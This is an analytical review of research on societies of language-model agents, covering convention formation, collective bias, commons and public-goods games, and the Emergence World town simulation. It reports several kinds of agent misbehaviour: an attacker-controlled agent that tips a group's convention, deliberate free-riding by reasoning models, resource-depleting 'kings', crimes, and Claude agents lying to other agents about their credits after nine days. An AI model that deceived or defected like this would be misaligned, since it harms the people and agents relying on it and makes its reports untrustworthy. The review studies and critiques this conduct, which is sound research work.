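Agents that start with different choices can become alike by adapting to one another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with the naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people settle on a shared word. Random pairs from a group of 24 agents chose simultaneously from ten letters, rather than the two in the version that Downes and colleagues re-ran. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and points from its last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention a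 wider group.

All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. Groups settled on a single letter by about round 15 with every model except the oldest Llama. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

The agents' convergence isn't surprising, since they earned points for matching. But some letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good. When the whole alphabet was available, the groups always settled on A because most agents chose it at the start. In other cases, groups had a favorite letter even though individual agents had no detectable preference at the start.

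Ashery and colleagues traced one such case, in which Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to establish a preference. Agents nearly always repeated their choice after a match and switched after a mismatch. After two mismatches in a row, however, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

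By their third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time. Each choice of M made the next agent more likely to find a match by choosing M, so a slight preference could grow into a consensus. Testing only first choices would have missed this bias, but a developer could find it by giving a single agent many invented histories, much as the researchers did. The bias also varies between models.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always chose the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger convention took a majority of 67%. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

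The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions instead of five. An attacker who controlled a single agent could sometimes change the behavior of a whole group, provided the attacker pushed towards an option the model already tended to choose.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply have learned about such games from their training data. They described the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models recognized a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the right strategy, and many also predicted that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code removes the other options after a match, which would make further matches more likely whatever the model did.

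Knowing the game could explain why agents agree, but not why they agree on M rather than Q. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) similarly argues that training data alone can't easily account for a collective bias that differs in strength and direction between models. The objection is stronger if the agents stand in for people, because they may just be repeating what researchers have written about people. It is weaker if they represent AI agents, because deployed agents will have learned from much the same texts as the simulated ones.

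### Larger groups

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the naming game to much larger groups. For each of four models, they recorded the probability that it would choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories. They then used these probabilities to run the game without calling the model again. Almost all the groups still reached agreement, even though this version has no rule that removes options after a match.

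Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create a new one. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100, and 100% (to three significant figures) with 1,000.

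Variety can disappear within groups and between them. Each small group of GPT-4o agents settles on one word, but different groups may choose different words. Large groups all choose the same word. A firm that tested only a few small groups might expect its agents to develop varied local habits, then find no such variety at full scale.

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found that agents often converge even when they gain nothing by it. Half the agents began with option "k" and half with "z". The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it all the others' current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku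 or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose "k" closely followed the formula

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents supporting "k" minus the share supporting "z", and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If "k" has 60% support, m is 0.2, and an agent chooses "k" with a probability of about 55% if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3. A majority shrinks towards half when β is below 1, and a small majority grows when β is above 1.

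Full agreement requires a stronger pull, meaning a larger β. When all the others agree, an agent still chooses the opposite option with probability of roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues use. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

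Most models also followed the majority less strongly as the group grew. Together, these effects limit the size of group that can reach full agreement in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

These limits apply to unanimity, but a group can be very uniform without being unanimous. By the same formula, about 96% of Llama 3 70B agents would be on the same side in a group of 30, the limit for that model. Somewhat larger groups would still be far from an even split.

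De Marzo and colleagues report that the limit grows roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Ability can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o had a much lower limit than GPT-4 Turbo despite being slightly newer. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, with only one simulation of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would agree in still larger groups if the trend has continued.

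The options in this experiment had no meaning, unlike most choices in an economy. When De Marzo and colleagues called the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" strongly enough to break the pattern. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that conformity alone can lead individually well-behaved agents into harmful collective states. That may be true, but this experiment couldn't show it, because neither option was better than the other.

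Larger groups had more difficulty agreeing in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, whereas in the naming game a larger group made the outcome more predictable. Flint and colleagues point out that the two designs give agents different information. In the naming game, an agent sees only its own last few interactions, however large the group. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw everyone's choices, so they had more to read as the group grew. We therefore need to know what deployed agents can see of one another, as well as how many there are, to predict how they will behave.

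### People and models learning from each other

People's beliefs enter a language model's training data, and the model's answers then influence what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could reduce the variety of beliefs and leave a population stuck with false ones. It supports the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of chatbot use.

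In the mathematical model, n people repeatedly make noisy measurements of some quantity. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People don't realize that the report already includes their own measurements, so they count these twice. If

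n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the double counting grows from round to round, early errors outweigh new measurements, and the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough.

Whether a large population reaches this danger depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. If it averaged 100 people by giving each a weight of 1/100, the condition would hold only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically meet the condition.

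The simulation had 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model. Each began with a belief about a topic debated on Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model, acting as an authority, read all the agents' beliefs and sent back a summary. The agents revised their views according to how much their instructions told them to trust it. A more capable model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On each of the four topics, the agents' beliefs moved close together, ending near either 0.1 or 0.9.

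The researchers built much of this convergence into the simulation by giving every agent the same summary and telling it how far to trust the source. The extreme final beliefs are more surprising, since a simple average of opposing views would lie near the middle. On one topic, the average belief started near 0.5 and finished around 0.9. But the feedback loop may not have caused this shift. The agents and the authority all ran on the same model, so they may have drifted towards that model's default position. Qiu and colleagues could test this by repeating the simulation with an authority that can't see the agents' beliefs. If the agents still ended near 0.9, the loop wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

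The records of chatbot use come from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart the concepts were. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the variety of the concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

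The study also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches that could be studied. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis linked new models to lower variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The p-value on the main measure was 0.07. The six versions use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

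A more basic problem is that a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data. It may be better at some tasks or answer in a different style, which may change what people ask. The WildChat results suggest that people's messages changed when the model changed, but they can't show that a feedback loop was the cause. People also don't reveal all their beliefs to a chatbot, so less varied messages don't necessarily mean less varied opinions.

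Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomized experiments, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. These experiments could show whether certain answers narrow people's ideas. Testing the whole feedback loop would also require training a new model on what those people wrote and having them use it.

### When agreement helps

Agreement is useful when making the same choice matters more than which choice is made. For example, agents that exchange invoices benefit from a common format, and the naming game suggests they could settle on one without a central authority. But they might not settle on the best format, and it could be hard to get them to switch afterward.

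Votes and markets depend on independent judgment. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five independent voters is right about 68% of the time, while a majority of 1,000 is almost always right. But 1,000 agents whose votes have a correlation of 0.2 are right only about as often as five independent ones. In a market, prices draw on the judgments of many traders, and one trader's mistake gives others a reason to take the opposite side, but if every agent makes the same mistake, no one is left to correct it. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, gives flash crashes as an example of unwanted synchronization among AI agents.

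A secret ballot would stop agents from copying one another, but it wouldn't remove errors that come from a shared model. Asking agents for their views privately before any discussion would help separate these two causes of agreement. Without that step, we can't tell whether near-unanimous votes, such as those in the long-running simulated society Emergence World, came from persuasion or from agents that agreed from the start.

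Using several models can reduce shared errors, much as mixing pricing algorithms can sometimes weaken collusion. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.2 between agents on the same model and 0.05 between agents on different models. Then 1,000 agents split equally among five models would be as informative as about 12 independent agents, compared with about five if they all used one model. If the correlation between models were 0.15, the figure would be only about six. An organization that buys models from five companies therefore still needs to check how often those models make the same mistakes.

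## Can agent societies preserve shared resources and rules?

Language-model agents that share a renewable resource have often destroyed it, sometimes in the first round. Newer models do better when there is enough for everyone, but they still tend to fail when the resource shrinks or when one agent has much more power than the others. The cause of these failures is hard to establish because agents that can't do the arithmetic and agents that are greedy leave similar records.

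### Five agents and a lake

The best-known test is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch. The program carries out all the choices at once and reveals them, and the agents then discuss whatever they like. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

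The agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If each takes 10, the 50 tons that remain grow back to 100. If each takes 12, only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. The next harvest leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the lake can't supply the 60 tons the agents want.

A single greedy agent can start the decline. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20, so the lake recovers only to 80. To restore it, the group must limit the next harvest to 30 tons, or 6 each. The greedy agent gains 10 tons and then gives up 4, while the others each give up 4 and gain nothing. If all five keep taking 10, the lake shrinks to 60 tons and then to 20, which is less than the 50 they need for the next harvest.

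Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each of three settings with the same arithmetic: the lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. The resource lasted the full year in eight runs with GPT-4o, seven with Claude 3 Opus, six with GPT-4-turbo, three with Qwen-110B and one with GPT-4. It never lasted the year with the other eight models in the main comparison. Several of them, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up everything in the first month, which gave each agent an average of 20 units instead of the 120 it would have received from a year of safe harvests.

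### Miscalculation, defection and unenforced rules

Three failures could produce the same overfishing. The agents may miscalculate, believing that 12 tons each is safe. They may know the limit and defect, taking more because it benefits them. Or they may agree on 10 tons each and then do nothing when one of them breaks the agreement. This last failure also begins with a defection, but the other agents could have contained it.

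Miscalculation probably explains much of the agents' failure to preserve the shared resource in Piatti and colleagues' 2024 simulation. In a separate test, models chose a catch on their own, and even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also preserved the resource for longer in the simulation. This correlation is weak evidence that miscalculation caused the failures, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

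Piatti and colleagues got firmer evidence by experimenting with the prompt. They added a sentence to each agent's memory to tell it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based the sentence on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted alike. Average survival rose by four months, but the sentence also included the safe amount, so the agents no longer had to work it out. In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio and colleagues (2026) tried other kinds of moral and social reasoning and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. They concluded that most of the improvement came from the numbers.

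Discussion also helped agents preserve the resource. Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, and reported that this led the agents to overuse the resource by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the safe amount. Talking may have helped them calculate that limit or made them more willing to respect it, but the experiment can't separate these effects because it removed discussion entirely.

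GovSim is less informative about enforcement, because its agents can complain about a greedy neighbour but can't fine or expel one. Piatti and colleagues tested how well an established group copes with a newcomer by letting four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then adding a fifth that cared only about its own profit. The resource survived in five of 15 runs, compared with eight without the newcomer. That difference could easily be due to chance, but catches also became much less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it, so persuasion was sometimes enough.

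### What newer models changed

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, a 2025 replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, still found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the universalization prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. But Silverio and colleagues tested more recent small models and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has only 14 billion parameters, reached a sustainable level of fishing. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason at length did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Newer models also depended less on being given an explicit limit.

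*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested a related game with four agents and a pool worth $120 that doubles in the same way. When the agents were equals, five of the six models in the main results preserved the pool in every run. The game is easier than GovSim because agents also earn money from what they leave in the pool. Taking another $3 earned an agent $1 but reduced each agent's share of the remainder by $0.75, so the immediate net gain was only $0.25.

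Much of this success disappeared when one agent had more power than the others. GPT-5 preserved the pool in all five runs when the agents had equal power. It did so again when one agent, the "boss", chose last but faced the same limit as the others. When a "king" chose last and could take everything that remained, the pool collapsed in all five runs, after about four rounds on average.

The four GPT-5 agents together earned an average of $185 in those runs, while each agent had earned about $231 among equals, so even the king must have been worse off, and the collapse wasn't profitable selfishness. An inability to do the arithmetic is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5 had already shown that it could manage the pool. GPT-4o's kings took less, and the pool survived in all five runs.

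Societies of equal agents can fail even when resources are plentiful. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where agents must eat. Each of five agents needed 7 tons a round and dropped out permanently if it couldn't cover a shortage from its savings. The lake could safely supply 50 tons a round, well above the 35 they needed. Even so, only 21 of 40 societies completed 12 rounds without anyone starving, and 11 had nobody left fishing at the end. Many of the models were small, so the strongest systems of 2026 may do better.

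### Paying to punish free-riders

In a public-goods game, agents cooperate by contributing to a shared fund rather than by limiting what they take. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each in every round. Each agent first chose between two groups, then decided how much to put into its group's fund. The program multiplied each group's fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, including those who had contributed nothing.

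If all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore does better by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do, even though all seven do better if they all contribute than if none do.

In one of the two groups, members could spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other, while the other group had no rewards or punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and no one punished, and 40 if everyone free-rode.

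The agents played 15 rounds without talking to each other. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Payoff per round | Joined the group with sanctions | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% | 0% |
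| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% | 69% |

The five lower rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the four conventional models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative. An o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff in a group that couldn't punish it. If we take that explanation at face value, the agent defected on purpose.

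The contrast is less clear for payoffs. GPT-4o-mini earned less than o1-preview and two of the three o3-mini versions. The results for o1-preview and the high-reasoning o3-mini come from one run each, compared with five for the other models. All these models are now old.

Punishment substantially reduced earnings. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, rewards only move tokens between agents, and each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in all. At their average contribution, agents running the high-reasoning o3-mini would have earned 47.5 tokens a round without punishment. They earned 37.0, so punishment cost each agent more than 10 tokens a round on average. They would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o agents earned the most because they contributed a fair amount and almost never punished. People in the experiment that inspired this one,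 by contrast, used more punishments than rewards.

Most of the models that cooperated well joined the group with sanctions, but the sanctions may not have caused the cooperation. The agents chose their own group, and cooperative models may have preferred the one with sanctions. The medium-reasoning o3-mini always joined that group and still earned less than the low-reasoning version, which usually stayed out. Assigning agents to groups at random would better test the effect of sanctions.

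Reasoning appears to help in GovSim and hurt in the public-goods game. Other differences between the experiments may be responsible, but the agents' incentives could also explain this. A GovSim agent that works out how the lake recovers learns that fishing less now can increase its own future catch. An agent that does the same kind of calculation in the public-goods game learns that contributing costs it money in that round. If so, reasoning would help when the main problem is miscalculation and make things worse when the main problem is the temptation to defect.

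### Cooperating with strangers

Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model, but deployed agents will also meet agents that other people designed. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that tested such encounters in the Concordia simulator. Twenty-five teams submitted agents without knowing the exact situations or partners those agents would face. Some tests placed a minority of unfamiliar agents among copies of a team's agent, and others put the team's agent in the minority.

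One scenario was a strike. If enough workers joined, the boss would raise everyone's wages, but each worker could earn more by continuing to work while the others went without pay. In another, two villages had to agree on a common defence against raiders and persuade their own people to support it.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required negotiation, persuasion, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion distinguished the best agents from a standard "rational agent" that Smith and colleagues used as a baseline, and the worst agents were poor at discouraging bad behaviour. A group of such agents might agree on a rule but fail to uphold it.

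All the teams had to use Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, so the contest compared the software they built around it and didn't measure how well today's best models cooperate with strangers. Several participants also reported much higher scores during development than in the final tests, which suggests they had tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

Curvo and colleagues' results with mixed groups are somewhat encouraging. They put DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in the same fishery, in ratios of four to one and two to three, and found that a stronger model could lead a weaker one to behave more sustainably. Persuading a striker not to return to work may be harder than persuading agents in GovSim to fish sustainably, because the GovSim agents can talk every month and have a common interest in preserving the fish.

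### Laws that enforce themselves

If unenforced agreements were the main problem, binding rules should solve it. Rehm tested this by letting agents write laws as short computer programs. The simulation ran each proposal on a copy of the world, showed voters a summary of its effects, and held a majority vote. It then applied approved laws automatically every round. Laws could cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or exile a member.

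In the fishery with plenty of fish, the share of societies that completed 12 rounds without starvation was 75% with laws and 52.5% without. The p-value was 0.035, but rose to 0.21 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so the benefit of laws is plausible but unproven. When the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65 tons, the share was 5% with or without laws. When it fell to 56 tons, none of the 40 societies without laws succeeded, and only one with laws did.

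A lake holding 56 tons of fish can safely supply 28 tons a round, enough for exactly four agents. Rehm traces much of the failure to votes on who should leave. Across all three fisheries, 17% of proposals would have exiled someone named in the summary, and only 1.6% of those passed. In a separate test, voters approved one exile law 8% of the time when the summary named the victim, but 55% of the time when the removal was delayed to a later round. Even voters who saw the full code, including the line that removed a member, were far more likely to approve the delayed version.

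The voters had some reason to refuse. In the fishery that shrank to 56 tons, 91 of the 118 bills that named agents to exile named at least two, although a healthy lake of that size could still feed four.

Another of Rehm's experiments suggests that exile wasn't the whole problem. Rehm gave 40 societies a shared reserve of 100 tons, which they could distribute by passing a law. The reserve was large enough to feed everyone if they fished sustainably, because even the smallest lake could safely supply all but 7 tons of what five agents needed each round, a shortfall of at most 84 tons over 12 rounds. Yet 29 societies still failed, and overfishing was about as common as without the reserve.

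Letting the models reason at length also raised the number of successes to 11 of 40 and reduced Rehm's measure of overfishing from 58% to 35%. Some of the failures without longer reasoning may therefore have been miscalculations. But agents that reasoned at length passed almost three times as many laws and were more willing to exile members, so better arithmetic can't explain all of the improvement.

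### An experiment that could tell the failures apart

Each of the three failures should respond to a different change, as the table sets out.

| Cause of failure | Tell agents the safe catch | Let agents pay to punish | Enforce their agreed limit automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| They miscalculate | Helps | Little effect | Little effect, since the limit is wrong |
| They know the limit but defect | Little effect | Helps if they use it | Helps |
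| They agree on a limit but don't enforce it | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

Piatti and colleagues made the first change, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offered agents the second, and Rehm nearly made the third. But their studies used different games and models, so we can't combine the results to estimate how often each failure occurs. A better experiment would make all three changes in the same fishery with the same models, and compare many runs of each version with the unchanged version.

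The researchers would also need to know what the agents believed. Before each harvest, they could copy every agent and ask the copy how much the group could safely take and how much it expected the others to take. The original agents would never see these questions, so their behaviour wouldn't be affected. If an agent's copy says the group can safely take 80 tons, the agent has miscalculated. If the copy correctly answers 50 and the agent still takes 20 for itself, the agent has defected, though it may have acted from distrust rather than greed if it expected the others to empty the lake.

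To detect weak enforcement, the researchers could count how often agents noticed that someone had broken an agreed limit but chose not to pay to punish them. They could also include a version without discussion, like the version of GovSim that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, which also omits the sentence telling agents the safe amount. In that version, agents see one another's past catches but can't explicitly agree on a limit, so a collapse can't be due to a broken agreement.

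## What happens when an agent society runs for days or weeks?

In the fishery experiments, each agent made only about a dozen decisions about how much to take. Other researchers have run agents for days, with hundreds or thousands of actions each, in case some problems take longer to appear. In a simulation called Emergence World, agents began to lie about money after nine days without misconduct. The researchers also concluded that agents adopt their neighbours' norms, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

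### Five copies of one town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment run by their employer, the startup Emergence AI. Ten agents live in a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The town's time and weather match New York's, and the agents can read real news and search the internet. They act through more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places.

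Five copies of the town ran for 15 days. Four of them each used one model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models. Roles, rules and starting resources were the same in all five.

Theft, violence and arson were illegal, but the agents had tools for all three. A new law needed the support of 70% of the agents and could, for example, add a tool, move money or remove an agent. Agents lost energy constantly and died if they ran out. To recharge, an agent had to go home and spend credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant.

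The crime figures in the table come from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest come from the paper.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These differences are enormous, but each row describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and say the overall outcome was consistent, but nobody outside the company can tell whether, for example, Grok's agents died out in every run or only in most.

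The models weren't evenly matched either. Akkil and colleagues chose cheap, fast models to limit costs and describe them as coming from the same price tier, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, and the version of Grok they used doesn't reason before it answers. Akkil and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of models.

### How the agents died

The Grok world lasted only about four days, but its crime rate alone doesn't explain the collapse. Gemini's agents committed crimes at the same pace, about 46 a day, and all ten survived. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with a machine-written summary, credits both Claude and Gemini with maintaining order, which is true of Gemini only if order means survival.

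Agents could die in two ways, by running out of energy or by being voted out. According to Emergence AI, the GPT-5-mini agents failed to do what was needed to survive, and all were dead within a week. At least one Grok agent had a similar problem. It told others it was dying and needed one credit, although it held about 15, and it never recharged.

These deaths therefore depend heavily on a rule that the designers chose. Without an energy meter, the GPT-5-mini world might have looked like a quiet town where little happened. The extinctions are evidence that some models neglect a need even when their instructions describe doing so as fatal, which is a weakness in an agent that has to run unattended. But we can't infer much from them about whether those agents could live together.

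The designers also encouraged some of the conflict. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, though it also noted that physical violence was criminal. The designers gave one agent, Anchor, the title of conflict mediator, but wrote in its role description that it should manufacture conflict and mentioned physical confrontations as a means. Another agent, Blackbox, was supposed to gather secrets and take what it could.

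Claude's agents received the same instructions and never threw a punch, so the model clearly mattered too. The crimes didn't depend on a long run. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, Anchor punched back, and five agents had broken the law by the end of the first day. This timing conflicts with the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to evolve distinct personalities.

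### The world without crime

Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, though their role descriptions strongly influenced some of these. For example, Flora, whose role was to propose taxes and make inaction expensive, proposed an "inaction tax".

Over the whole run, the Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, although the prompt had told them not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues treat any approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. That may be right, but the voting rule made the rate look higher. The proposer's support counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six other agents voted for it. The average was 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting usually stopped around that point. The 98% doesn't include the three agents who hadn't yet voted, and they might have agreed or objected.

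Two press accounts misread this figure. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, counts all 332 votes as votes in favour. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* says that the agents passed 98% of the proposals. That can't be right if each proposal needed six votes, because about 325 votes in favour could pass at most 54 of the 58, or 93%.

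The description of Claude as the safest also needs qualifying, because Angelo relied on the company's post, which gives counts of crimes but not of lies. For the paper, Akkil and colleagues used a language model to look for deception in all 70,489 actions across the five worlds, then checked what it flagged against the town's financial records and other logs. In the typical confirmed case, a Claude agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, although the records showed that it still had credits. The prompt displayed an agent's balance at every turn, so an innocent mistake is unlikely.

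The Claude world had 18 verified deceptions, the most of any world, but its lead is uncertain. A lie told to five agents counted five times, and all the flagged messages in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Grok's agents had four verified deceptions in about four days, nearly the same daily rate. The mixed world had 12 verified deceptions and nine more flagged statements that could not be checked. If all nine were lies, its total would be 21. The Claude total, however, excludes 11 messages in which agents spread falsehoods as part of experiments they had announced.

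The timing of the language model's flags in the Claude world is more informative than their total. They all came after the first nine days, so a week-long test would have found no crimes and no lies. With only one reported run, we can't say whether Claude agents generally start lying at about this stage, but the result is a good reason to test agents for longer than a week if they will work for longer than a week.

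The platform may have caused some apparent falsehoods. The survivors of the mixed world passed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux. The town hall's administrator, another language-model agent, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Two survivors published a letter welcoming Lux, and Akkil and colleagues' audit lists the invention of Lux as confirmed misinformation. But an agent that believed the administrator would have been mistaken about Lux rather than lying.

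### Do agents absorb their neighbours' norms?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They call this normative drift. Their main evidence is a comparison of the percentage of each model's actions that broke the law in its own world and in the mixed one.

| Model | Own world | Mixed world | Agents in mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
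| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |

Grok's rate changed the most, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the restraining influence of a law-abiding majority. However, its rate in the Grok world covers all ten roles, while its rate in the mixed world covers only the scientist, the toolmaker and Blackbox. Gemini played Anchor, who was instructed to manufacture conflict, and Flora and Mira, whose instructions included destabilizing rivals and engineering other agents' interactions. Anchor and Flora were two of the three agents in the Grok world's first reported fight. Grok's rate could therefore have fallen just because other models played the more combative roles.

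The risk researcher, Kade, broke the law in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok world, compared with 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed world, so role alone can't explain how often an agent breaks the law. The difference suggests that the model matters a great deal, although Kade's neighbours differed too. To find out whether neighbours matter, we could compare Grok's scientist, toolmaker and Blackbox in the mixed world with the same three agents in the all-Grok world. Akkil and colleagues have released the logs, so this comparison would need no new runs.

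It is also unclear which norms the Grok agents would have absorbed. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown of the mixed world. Most agents were therefore law-abiding, but these two raised the average crime rate. The paper's figures imply that the non-Grok agents broke the law in about 1.6% of their actions, roughly four times the Grok agents' rate. Akkil and colleagues call this same population a "low-violation majority" when they explain Grok's improvement and a "high-violation majority" when they praise Claude's agents for doing research in spite of it.

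Claude's rise consists of three acts out of 8,168, all by the Claude agent Kade against Flora. By the tenth day, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice. Threats don't count as crimes under the paper's definition. IFLScience described this episode as "a few violent crimes", and Emergence AI's post says that multiple Claude-based agents adopted coercive tactics, although the other Claude agent in that world, Lovely, committed no crimes.

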